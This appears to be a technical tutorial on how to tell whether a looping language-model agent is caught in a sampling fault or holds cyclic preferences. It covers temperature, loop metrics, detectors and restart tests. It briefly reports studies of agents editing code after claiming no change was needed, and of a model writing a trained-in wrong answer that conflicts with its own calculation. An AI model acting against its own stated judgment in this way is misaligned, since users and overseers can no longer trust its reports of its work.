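# Testing whether a looping AI agent has cyclic preferences or a sampling fault

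## Loops, sampling and cyclic preferences

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a neural network that continues text, to carry out a task over many steps, such as fixing a bug or searching a company's records. Sometimes an agent loops, adopting one option, switching to a second, then to a third, and then returning to the first, often with a sensible reason for each switch. The cause may be a sampling fault, which is a problem in how the program draws words from the model. It may also be what decision theorists call a cyclic preference, in which the agent prefers the second option to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, and so always has a reason to switch. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how agents produce text and some care with the word "preference".

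### How an agent arrives at its next step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each pick. *Power-SMC* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, expresses the rule as raising each probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

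$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of T = 1 leaves them unchanged. At T = 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2, it takes their square roots and rescales, which gives about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. In the limit, the program always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

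At any temperature above zero, the sampler picks each token at random, using a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed with the same probabilities should give the same text, and a new seed gives another run from the same probabilities. In practice, reusing the seed may not reproduce the text, because hosted models can return different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, as the AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

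An agent adds a layer on top of this. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding agents, separates the model, which only takes in text and returns text, from the harness, the ordinary code around it. The harness starts a history with the task, sends the history to the model and appends the reply. If the reply requests a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs tests, the harness carries out the request, appends the output and calls the model again. The run ends when a reply requests no tool. Engineers call this cycle "the agent loop", and it is a normal part of every agent. The fault that is also called a loop is a stretch of a run in which the agent returns to an earlier state and repeats the moves that followed.

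*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same mechanism in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a tool call, the new prompt begins with the entire old prompt, unchanged. Everything the model reads before its next step is its context, and most of a long context may be the agent's own earlier output. Models can only process a limited amount of text at once, so when the context passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute.

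The model therefore decides again at every step, and its last decision affects the next only through the context and the state of the files. It also never faces exactly the same choice twice in one run. When an agent first compares two designs, the context contains the task and some code. The second time, the context also contains a record that the agent picked one design and then dropped it.

That record can itself cause trouble, because text tends to raise the chance of its own repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed with the early model GPT-2 that decoding methods which seek out the most probable text get stuck in repetition, and that each repeat of a phrase made the next more likely. The problem has outlived GPT-2: reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, often loop at low temperature,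 as Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*

### The storage example

Suppose a coding agent is asked to make a small web service store its users' settings. It starts with a flat file, an ordinary text file on disk (A). When it rereads its work, it notices that two requests could write to the file at once and corrupt it, so it moves the settings to a database (B). Some steps later, it notices that every page view now waits on a database query, so it moves them to a faster in-memory cache (C). Then it notices that a restart would wipe the cache, and it returns to the flat file (A). Twenty steps later, it raises the problem of simultaneous writes again.

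The looped options are the file, the database and the cache. A reversal is any step where the agent abandons an option it had adopted, and a lap is one full round of the loop.

The example is invented, but coding agents do undo and redo their own work. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask two coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to refactor code (tidy it without changing what it does) ten times in a row. The code was already fairly clean. They counted program elements, such as methods, that disappeared and later came back. On 50 short algorithm programs, GPT-5.4-mini produced 1.32 of these per program, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 0.02. Agents deleted their own additions far more often. GPT-5.4 did so 13 times per program and GPT-5.5 did so 1.5 times.

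Jiang and colleagues attribute this to over-compliance, with the agents making more changes because the user kept asking for them. On the one program where they varied reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 rolled back and rebuilt more of its work at higher effort. These counts can be explained without a circular ranking of designs. If a storage loop appears in a session where a person kept typing "improve this", there is more reason to suspect the prompts than the agent's preferences.

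### Repeated words and repeated decisions

The storage loop repeats a series of decisions, though the wording may change on every lap, with different file names and a new argument for the database. Many of the loops that engineers run into are simpler. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly called the same tool with identical arguments, for instance to read a file that did not exist, and a detector for such repeated calls. An agent in this kind of loop is not adopting or dropping options, so the loop contains no options for it to have preferences between.

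Pipis and colleagues also identified loops by repeated wording. They counted a reasoning model's response as looping if any 30-gram, a run of thirty consecutive units of text, appeared in it at least twenty times. This rule could miss a storage agent that keeps migrating back and forth if its wording doesn't repeat that often.

Still, the text a model has already written can be the cause of a loop even when the wording changes each time, because such a loop can be an early stage of word-for-word repetition. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) grouped a reasoning model's sentences by its internal state while it wrote them. Before the model began to repeat itself word for word, it was already cycling through a fixed set of groups, writing sentences that were worded differently but meant much the same.

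Temperature acts on single tokens, but a decision usually takes several, so the option an agent chooses at temperature zero is not necessarily the one it chooses most often at T = 1. In a made-up case, the storage agent opens its next sentence with "Postgres" (a database system) with probability 0.4, and then always chooses the database. With probability 0.6 it opens with "Let's", after which it chooses the file with probability 0.4, the cache with 0.35 and the database with 0.25. Over many runs at T = 1, the agent chooses the database 55% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), the file 24% and the cache 21%. Under greedy decoding (T = 0), it always opens with "Let's" and then chooses the file. At T = 0.5, it chooses the database about 43% of the time, if a single token determines the outcome at each of the two steps.

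*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sharpening each token separately, unlike sharpening whole passages, favours tokens that lead to several unlikely continuations over tokens that lead to a few likely ones. Changing the temperature can therefore change which option wins without any change to the model.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y (written X ≻ Y). Strict preference is asymmetric, so if X ≻ Y, then not Y ≻ X. Philosophers usually count this as part of what the word means. Transitivity, the condition that if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z, is much more controversial, and people may well violate it. A cyclic preference, which in the storage example would be B ≻ A, C ≻ B and A ≻ C, is one such violation.

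A chooser can have cyclic preferences without being stupid. The encyclopedia describes a case in which someone compares boxes of Christmas ornaments, and a different ornament decides each comparison. The storage agent may similarly be comparing file with database on safety under simultaneous writes, database with cache on speed, and cache with file on what survives a restart. Each judgment is defensible by its own criterion, but together they don't produce a ranking.

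The classic objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector with cyclic preferences over three stamps pays a dealer 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. After three swaps she holds the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, which is disputable. A looping agent clearly does incur a loss, because looping uses computing time and produces migrations that someone may have to review.

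Cyclic preferences also don't determine a choice among all three options, because every option loses to another and none is best. An agent that has to choose anyway must do so on some other basis, perhaps the order in which the options appear.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) takes the modest view that a model's choices can look as if they came from a preference ordering, whatever goes on inside the model. That is enough for testing, although philosophers who take preferences to be states of mind may deny that language models have any. On this view, an agent has a cyclic preference if it has a stable disposition to choose B over A, C over B and A over C when the options and circumstances are held fixed. A single looping run cannot show that the disposition is stable or that the circumstances stayed fixed.

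### What a loop of actions leaves open

A run that goes from A to B to C and back to A contains three choices, each made once and each from a different context. Chance alone can produce such a run. Suppose the agent has no ranking and at each review switches to one of the other two options with equal probability. Its first move can go either way, its second goes to the untried option half the time, and its third returns to the start half the time, so one run in four completes a lap in three moves. Two laps in the same direction require the next five moves after the first to go the right way, which happens in one run in 32. A second lap is therefore better evidence of a systematic cause, but that cause could easily be the record of the first lap in the context.

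New information could also explain a loop, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If the agent moves the settings to the cache and then reads in the deployment notes that the server restarts every night, moving them back to disk is a correction, even though the sequence of actions looks the same. An agent might also draw on several rankings, each consistent, that look cyclic only when the choices are pooled, as Chawla and colleagues propose for language models.

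An intransitive cycle needs at least three options. Suppose the agent switches repeatedly between a file and a database. For a preference over these fixed options to drive the loop, the agent would have to prefer each to the other at once, which the asymmetry of preference rules out. The loop must instead come from noise, new information, or a state-dependent preference, which changes with what the agent already holds or has done.

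Random sampling alone can produce many reversals. If the agent chooses afresh at each review and picks the database with probability p, two successive choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Over twenty reviews, the agent reverses itself about nine or ten times if p is 0.5 and three or four times if p is 0.9. If p is 0.99, it usually doesn't reverse at all.

State-dependent preferences are easy to mistake for cyclic ones. An agent that always notices the faults of whatever it has just built will prefer the database while it is using the file, and the file while it is using the database. These preferences don't contradict each other, because choosing the database while using the file is a different circumstance from choosing it while already using the database. State-dependence could also explain a loop among three options, so a test for cyclic preferences has to keep the agent's situation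 fixed while varying the pair of options it compares.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a real two-option loop during training, which it calls "answer thrashing". On one geometry problem, the model kept computing an area of 24 but writing 48. Training had rewarded 48 by mistake, and Anthropic traced the wrong answer to an internal feature that was active as soon as the model read the problem. Of the possible sources, state-dependence is probably the nearest fit, since the answer depended on whether the model was calculating or stating a result. Even if that is not the source, the loop did not come from an intransitive ranking of 24 and 48.

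### Why the cause matters

If the storage loop is a sampling pathology, caused by how the program draws tokens or by earlier text making its own repetition more likely, then a change to decoding can stop it. The usual first try is to raise the temperature, but this may only partly work. Higher temperature removed most of the looping in the models that Pipis and colleagues tested, but smaller models still wrote longer chains of reasoning than they needed. Duan and colleagues found that some loops of repeated digits persisted even at T = 1.

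If the agent has a cyclic preference, the same change can stop the looping without removing its cause. With more randomness in sampling, some reversals don't happen, so the agent may finish on one of the three options and leave a log that looks normal. But it would still trade that option for another if offered the choice, and the next run may finish on a different one. Capping the number of steps doesn't fix the preference either, and the cap then determines which option the user gets. If the agent starts from the file, a harness that halts it after 20 reversals leaves the settings in the cache, while one that halts it after 21 leaves them in the file.

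An agent with cyclic preferences needs a ranking from outside the cycle, such as an instruction that surviving a restart matters more than speed. That instruction would not fix a loop caused by sampling at low temperature. If the agent went back to disk because it had learned about the nightly restarts, forcing it to stay with the cache would lose the users' settings.

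## Recording the loop and listing its possible causes

Most of the messages, tool calls and outputs in an agent's log have nothing to do with the loop. Before running any test, an investigator has to work out which options the agent adopted, in what order, and what it had read before each change. Some investigations end at this step because the investigator finds that the harness, a broken tool or a missing record caused the loop.

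### Turning the log into a graph

The log is easiest to work with as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action that changes the state. In the storage example, the nodes are the file (A), the database (B) and the cache (C), and the arrows are the migrations. A loop is a closed path that the agent follows more than once.

The hard part is deciding when two states count as the same. If the state includes everything the agent has read, no state ever recurs, because the context grows at every step. In text games and simulated households, *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) identifies a state by a few facts, such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are available. The paper leaves out the history and the step number, which change even when the agent is getting nowhere. It also matches pairs of state and action, because repeating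 an action can make sense once the state has changed.

It is harder to tell when code has returned to an earlier state. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) treats the text of the source files as the state of a coding run. This is precise, but renaming a single variable produces a new state. To check whether deleted code had come back, Jiang and colleagues used a program that compares named elements and can match a method to its renamed version. Even methods are too fine a unit for the storage loop, so the investigator has to read the changes and assign a label such as "settings are stored in a flat file".

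Labels can also be too loose. Suppose the agent returns to the flat file but adds a lock so that two requests can't write at once. That is a fourth option (D), and A → B → C → D is not a lap. It's safer to write down what counts as each option before counting laps, because with loose enough labels almost any long run appears to contain one. The investigator should also save the full context of each step alongside the graph, since the agent's own earlier text may be causing the loop.

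### Counting laps with the loop ratio

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents from their logs, defines a cycle as a stretch of the run that starts and ends in the same state, with no state repeated in between:

$$l_{ij} = [s_i, a_i, \dots, a_{j-1}, s_j], \qquad s_i = s_j$$

Here s stands for a state and a for an action. A single action that changes nothing also counts as a cycle. A loop is a cycle that exactly repeats the cycle just before it, with the same states and the same actions. The loop ratio is the share of the run that the agent spends in loops:

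$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{actions in loops}}{\text{all actions}}$$

The first lap doesn't count towards the ratio, because an agent might go round once, learn something and take a new path.

Take an invented trace in which the storage agent starts with no storage at all (N):

N → A → B → C → A → B → C → A → B → C → A

The trace has ten actions. The first sets up the file, and the other nine are the same three-action sequence run three times. The second and third runs repeat the first, so six of the ten actions count as looping, and the ratio is 0.6.

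This calculation counts whole laps from A. *TIDE*'s formula, read literally, would also count the same laps starting from B and from C, for a total of 12 loop actions in a run of 10. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a study of a model working on a lockbox puzzle, avoids double counting by choosing the set of non-overlapping repeats that covers as much of the run as possible.

Real logs need cleaning first. Between migrations, the agent reads files and runs tests. Each of these steps leaves the storage unchanged, so it forms a small cycle of its own, and a lap with such a step in the middle no longer meets the definition of a cycle. The simplest fix is to drop every step that doesn't change the option and compute the ratio on the rest.

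The direction of each lap also matters, because laps in both directions are evidence against a cyclic preference. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C has no reason to go straight from A to C. If an agent goes A → B → C → A and then A → C → B → A, its loop ratio is zero. It has still made six reversals, so counting reversals alone would miss the change of direction.

On FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without falling into holes, *TIDE* reports a loop ratio of 63.3% for the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct, 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include cases where an agent repeatedly walks into the same wall, so they don't measure how often agents cycle among options they have considered.

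### Finding repeats automatically

Most detectors in working systems look for exact repeats. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* turns each tool call and its arguments into a short fingerprint and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also compares the output, so a repeated call counts only if it returns the same thing as before. This method rightly ignores an agent that reruns its tests after a change and gets a new result, but it would miss a stuck agent if the output included the time of day.

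The *Agent Stuck Detector* in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has a rule that applies when two different pairs of action and output alternate for at least six cycles. None of these rules would reliably detect the storage agent's loop, because the agent moves among three options, a full loop may take more than 20 calls, and the file names may differ each time.

Other detectors look for repeated wording. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* treats a phrase that keeps recurring at the end of a response as a separate problem from a repeated tool call. Like the rule that Pipis and colleagues used, checking for recurring phrases finds repeated text but can miss a decision that the agent keeps reversing in different words each time.

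A looser method is to look for repeated sequences of tools, whatever the arguments. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) tested this on 30 bug-fixing tasks. In ordinary runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matching sequences of tool names flagged three loops, and matching labels such as "edit" or "failed test" flagged one. Looking for approximately similar stretches of the run, based on features such as arguments, errors and the length of the agent's reasoning, flagged 36. Yang, Liu and Sun concluded that tool names alone can't separate reasonable iteration from a loop, since fixing a bug normally means alternating between editing and testing. The similarity method also makes mistakes. They checked eight of its flags by hand on one task and judged six to be justified.

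A language model can also judge whether a log shows a loop. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, give a model two adjacent log segments of equal length and ask whether the second repeats the meaning of the first without progress. This could catch a storage loop in which every lap has new wording. But one lap may take eight steps and the next eleven, so segments of equal length may not line up with the laps. The method is also slow, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidate segments.

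Bi and colleagues' system correctly identified the kind of failure in 42% to 46% of cases. The test covered ten kinds of failure, most of them planted in the logs on purpose, and the system's accuracy on loops alone is unknown. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better.

The judge's results also depend on how its instructions are worded. The prompt in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) defines an action as repetitive only if it follows negative feedback from the environment. Every migration in the storage loop succeeds, so a judge following that prompt should find no repetition. For a loop of decisions, it seems best to have a model propose where each lap begins and ends, and then to check its proposals against the changes in the files.

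A run can repeat a call and still succeed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a repeated call, compared with 12% of those that didn't.

### Causes outside the agent's choice

Sometimes an agent keeps going because its harness keeps calling it. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built IAL-Scan, a program that searches an agent's source code for paths that can keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 projects and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 of them. Seventeen were retries with no limit. In one project, the harness requests a plan from the model again whenever the reply fails to parse, however many times that happens. They found these faults by analysing code rather than watching agents run, so the figures don't show how often the faults cause loops in practice.

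A fault like this could produce the whole storage loop. If a checking program rejects every design, the agent may try the file, the database and the cache, have no other designs to try, and start again. The investigator should find out what triggered each new call. If the agent had declared the task finished and the harness called it again, the agent did not choose to continue.

A person who keeps asking for improvements can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues found that, on Java coursework, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no further change was needed. It's hard to read those edits as a preference for the new version.

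A broken tool can also cause a loop. If a test fails because the test machine has no network connection, the agent may blame the file, then the database, then the cache. The log will show the same error before every reversal. Repairing the tool and running the agent again should show whether the tool caused the loop.

The agent may also loop because its context no longer shows what it has already done. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and tested each with and without the record of the latest tool call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. An agent that has lost the record of its first pass through the loop may repeat it simply because it is solving the same problem from the same starting point. But having the record doesn't always prevent repetition. When the harness summarized long histories, the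 same model still repeated a call that appeared word for word in its context in about a quarter of runs. So the investigator has to check what was in the context at each reversal, but can't assume that the agent used it.

Finally, the agent may have had a good reason to return to A. For each return, the investigator can list what the agent has read since it last abandoned that option. If the list includes the nightly restarts from the earlier example, going back to the file is a correction. A new fact justifies a return only if it is relevant to the choice, and most of what an agent reads between two migrations will not be. If the agent learns about the restarts, goes back to the file and then repeats the cycle without learning anything else relevant, the repetition still needs explaining.

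### Five remaining hypotheses

If none of these causes explains the loop, there are five other possibilities. One is a sampling fault, in which decoding or the influence of earlier text produces the reversals.

Another possible cause is a near-tie, where the agent chooses between two options at close to even odds. If all three pairs are near-ties, each review is almost a coin toss. *TIDE* offers some evidence against this for the loops it examined, because the models' choice of action was much less random inside loops than outside them. However, the models wrote an analysis before each action. The choice may have been close to even until the analysis settled it, in which case the action would show little randomness even in a near-tie.

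The agent may instead have a mixture of orderings, meaning that it draws one of several consistent rankings at each review. One ranking might put speed first and another might put safety first. The last two possibilities are a state-dependent preference, which changes with what the agent already holds or has done, and a cyclic preference, which stays the same regardless of these.

Four tests can help separate these hypotheses. The investigator can rerun the agent at other temperatures and with other seeds, clear or summarize its context without changing the files, ask it to compare the options two at a time, or ask whether it endorses each reversal. Endorsing a reversal means judging that the change was right and should stand. The predictions in the table follow from the definitions of the hypotheses. No published study appears to have checked them together by running all four tests on the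 same loop.

| Hypothesis | Other temperatures and seeds | Cleared context, same files | Comparisons in pairs | Endorsement of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling pathology | Loop depends on the settings and usually weakens at higher temperature | Loop stops, at least until similar text builds up again | A consistent ranking | Agent calls the reversals a mistake |
| Near-tie | Order of options changes with the seed, and laps run in both directions | Next choice stays close to even | At least one pair close to 50–50 | Weak, and may change when the investigator asks again |
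| Mixture of orderings | Order changes with the seed, with fewer reversals at low temperature if one ranking dominates | Next choice still varies from run to run | Answers from a single draw fit one ranking, but pooled answers may form a circle | Depends on which ranking the agent draws when asked |
| State-dependent preference | Reversals continue at most settings | Loop continues if the option in place drives it, and stops if the history does | Answers change with the option described as already in place | Agent endorses a reversal from the state in which it made it, but perhaps not from another |
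| Cyclic preference | Laps keep the same direction at most settings | Loop continues in the same direction from any of the three options | B over A, C over B and A over C, each well above half the time | Agent endorses each reversal taken singly |

A loop may match more than one row, because it can have several causes. The storage agent might make its first lap because the three options are nearly tied, and its later laps because the record of the first has made the same moves more likely. Clearing the context would then end the regular laps, but the agent would still waver between the options. In another case, an agent with a cyclic preference might stop after one lap because it can see that it has returned to its starting option, and start looping only when a summary removes that record.

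## Varying the temperature and the random seed

An investigator can check whether a loop depends on sampling by returning the agent to a point just before a reversal and running it from there many times at different temperatures. If the reversal happens only at low temperature, the low temperature was probably sustaining the loop. If it happens at every usable temperature, it has a stronger cause than the temperature setting, though not necessarily a preference.

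### Restarting the agent before a reversal

Suppose the investigator picks the step where the storage agent switches from the file to the database. They save the files and the complete context at that point and restore both before each run, so that no run starts with changes made by another. The saved copy should include anything else the agent can alter, such as the database server.

The restart point must come before the agent's reasoning about the move, not just before the tool call. Suppose the reasoning favours the database in 60% of runs, and the agent acts on its reasoning 99% of the time. Restarting after reasoning that favours the database would make the move look almost certain, when the agent makes it in only about 60% of runs.

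The investigator then runs the agent at several temperatures, such as 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with many seeds at each. Other settings stay the same, including top-p, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. For each run, the investigator records which option the agent moves to and whether it completes a lap within a fixed number of steps. Recording only the option takes much less compute, because the run can end as soon as the agent commits to one.

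Small samples give only rough percentages. If 18 of 20 runs repeat the reversal, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, is 70% to 97%. If 15 of 20 do so at a higher temperature, the interval is 53% to 89%, so the two results are compatible with no change. With the same percentages from 100 runs at each temperature, the intervals are 83% to 94% and 66% to 82% and no longer overlap.

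### Temperature and looping in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on temperature and looping. They gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which makes 7,200 responses per model. They identified looping with the 30-gram rule described earlier.

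Several of the models were "students" trained on reasoning written by a larger "teacher" model. Under greedy decoding, the small student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. Three students of another teacher, DeepSeek-R1, looped in 76%, 49% and 37% of responses, and the smallest looped most. Looping became less common as the temperature rose.

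A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop about as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. Most models also looped more on harder problems, which fits this explanation. The exceptions were the Phi-4 reasoning models, which often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it.

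The researchers also ran a small version of the restart test. On one problem, about sorting twelve letters into two-letter words, the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, kept restating how the letters in a word are ordered. The researchers cut its text where the final loop began and had the student and the teacher each continue from there five times under greedy decoding. The student looped in all five continuations and the teacher in none.

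These five trials are not independent, because greedy runs from the same text vary only through small differences in computation. The teacher's five continuations contained just two distinct texts. In a more informative comparison, Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each model at T = 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for any of the insights needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one insight in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At T = 1, the counts were 8 and 32. More randomness helped the student, but most of its continuations still contained none of the insights.

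On another problem, the result depended on where the researchers cut the text. When they restarted from the student's first contradiction, the teacher found the mistake and reached the right answer in all five continuations. The teacher looped in all five continuations when they restarted from a later point, after the student had looped several times. The existing text may have caused a loop that the model would otherwise have avoided.

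For this reason, it's worth restarting the storage agent from one point in the first lap and another in a later lap. Temperature may also have less effect at the later point. In two looping responses that Pipis and colleagues examined, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the loop went on, leaving little chance of drawing any other token.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) studied a behavior closer to the storage agent's repeated decisions. In a substantial fraction of failed attempts on AIME 2025, under both greedy decoding and top-p sampling, the model kept resuming a line of reasoning that it had already found to be wrong. Random sampling therefore doesn't reliably stop a model from returning to a rejected idea.

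Larger models looped less in that study too. But Duan and colleagues used prompts designed to trigger repetition and found no significant link between looping and model size. A large model is therefore not enough reason to rule out a sampling fault.

### Two ways a model can learn to loop

The first mechanism that Pipis and colleagues propose is a kind of risk aversion. At some point in a problem, the model can either take the correct next step, which is hard to identify, or go back to something it has already done, which is easy. If it can't tell the correct step from several others, it divides its probability among them. The probability of going back isn't divided, so going back can become the most likely single move.

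Their Proposition 1 makes this exact. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct "hard" action. In the training data, the correct action follows with probability 1 − p, and the same easy action follows with probability p in every situation. A learner that can't tell the situations apart must use one set of probabilities for all of them. Let q₀ be its probability for the easy action and qᵢ its probability for hard action i. Training minimizes the average loss:

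$$L = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to one. At the minimum under that constraint, p/q₀ and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) all equal the same constant. Adding up the probabilities shows that the constant is 1, which gives:

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Greedy decoding picks the easy action whenever its probability p is greater than (1 − p)/n, where n is the number of hard actions the learner confuses with each other. If p is 0.3, this happens when n is three or more, even though going forward has a probability of 0.7 in the training data.

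Pipis and colleagues tested this by training small models to walk through a graph. Each walk goes from a start node to a junction with five paths, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training walks, the next move was forward along the correct path with probability 0.7 and a reset to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't pick out the correct path should give 0.14 to each of the five and 0.3 to the reset. Under greedy decoding, the trained models bounced back and forth between the start and the junction. In one version of the task, they gave the reset an average probability of about 0.35, higher than the 0.3 in the training data.

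The storage agent could loop for the same reason. Suppose it has moved the settings to the cache and noticed that a restart would wipe them. It might keep the cache and fix this in one of five ways, such as saving a copy every minute or on shutdown, each with probability 0.14. It might instead go back to the file, with probability 0.30. Greedy decoding would send the agent back to the file every time because that is the most likely single option, although at T = 1 the agent would keep the cache in 70% of runs.

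The second mechanism doesn't need a hard step. Pipis and colleagues trained models on walks that chose among the five paths at random, so a perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained models gave some paths slightly higher probabilities than others, and these small errors persisted. On 96.7% of consecutive visits to the junction, the same path had the highest probability. Under greedy decoding, the models kept taking the same one or two paths.

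Training on walks that favoured unvisited paths weakened this habit but didn't remove it. In the strongest version, the same path still came first on 61.6% of consecutive visits, whereas a perfect learner under greedy decoding would never repeat a path.

At low temperature, a small but persistent lean in each choice can make an agent with three nearly tied options loop regularly in one direction rather than wander in both. A one-way loop therefore doesn't rule out near-ties, and the investigator has to raise the temperature to see how small the lean is.

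### How much a choice changes with temperature

Temperature's effect depends on how far the chosen move leads the alternatives and on how many alternatives there are. The table applies the temperature formula to three made-up choices, treating each option as a single token.

| Probabilities at T = 1 | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset at 0.30, five forward moves at 0.14 each | 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
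| Reversal at 0.52, one alternative at 0.48 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Reversal at 0.90, one alternative at 0.10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

At T = 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives 0.09 for the reset and 0.0196 for each forward move, so the reset's share of the total is 48%. In the last row, at T = 2, taking square roots turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

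All three choices look the same under greedy decoding, so a loop at temperature zero is almost no evidence of how strongly the agent favours each move. At T = 1, the three choices are easy to tell apart with enough runs.

Raising the temperature reduces full laps more than single reversals. Suppose that at each review the agent either makes the next reversal or declares the task finished. If it makes each reversal with probability 0.9 at T = 1, it completes a lap of three in 73% of runs. At T = 2, it still makes each reversal 75% of the time, but completes a lap in only 42% of runs. A drop in laps can therefore look like the end of the loop even though the agent still usually makes each reversal.

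If the loop disappears when the temperature is raised from T = 0 to T = 1, at least one of its reversals probably had no large lead over the alternatives. That reversal might have been a near-tie, or an easy move back while several other options split the remaining probability. A strong cyclic preference becomes unlikely, because an agent that makes each choice nine times in ten at T = 1 should still loop there. A weak cyclic preference is still possible. For example, an agent that chooses B over A, C over B and A over C 60% of the time each has a majority cycle, meaning that it makes each of these choices more than half the time, but it would complete the cycle in only about 22% of runs.

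If the loop continues in the same direction at T = 1, near-ties are unlikely to be the cause. The cause could still be a cyclic preference, a state-dependent preference, a strong error from training, or the influence of the agent's earlier text. Changing the temperature can't distinguish between these, since each can give the next move a probability of 0.9.

### What higher temperatures can hide

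The length of a run can reveal a cause that higher temperature has only masked. In the graph task with the hard choice, responses at T = 1 averaged 105.5 tokens in one version, compared with 24.8 for a perfect learner. In the task where the models had only slight biases among equally good paths, the averages were 44.7 and 27.7. Pipis and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature works reasonably well when the learning errors are small but is more a stopgap when they are large. The investigator should also record how many reversals the storage agent makes and how long it takes to finish. If it no longer completes laps but still needs four times as many steps as a normal run, the cause of the loop is probably still there.

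Very high temperatures can also hide a real preference. The figure of 0.75 at T = 2 assumes only two possible tokens, but a model's vocabulary contains many thousands. Suppose the favoured token has probability 0.9 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. At T = 2, the favoured token's probability drops below 1%, and the output is mostly nonsense unless top-p or a similar limit removes the unlikely tokens. An agent that can't write working code may stop looping only because it can't finish a migration. It's best to stay at or below T = 1 in most cases and record whether each run still produces usable work.

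Even at moderate temperatures, the table's arithmetic doesn't directly apply to a decision that takes many tokens, because temperature also affects the reasoning that leads to the choice. The storage agent's reasoning might mention the risk of simultaneous writes in most runs at T = 0.3 but in fewer at T = 1. The investigator can measure how the share of reversals changes with temperature, but can't use the formula to calculate the share at one temperature from the share at another.

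### Different results at temperature zero

Greedy runs from the same restart point should be identical, but often they aren't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect that order. When two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding can change which one scores higher, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

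Thinking Machines sampled 1,000 completions of a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The texts differed because the batch size varied with the load on the server, which changed the order in which the code added numbers. When the code used the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

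Other parts of the software can also affect the output. Verma (2026) changed only the code that computes attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another, and this altered the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts (*Inference for Reasoning Models*).

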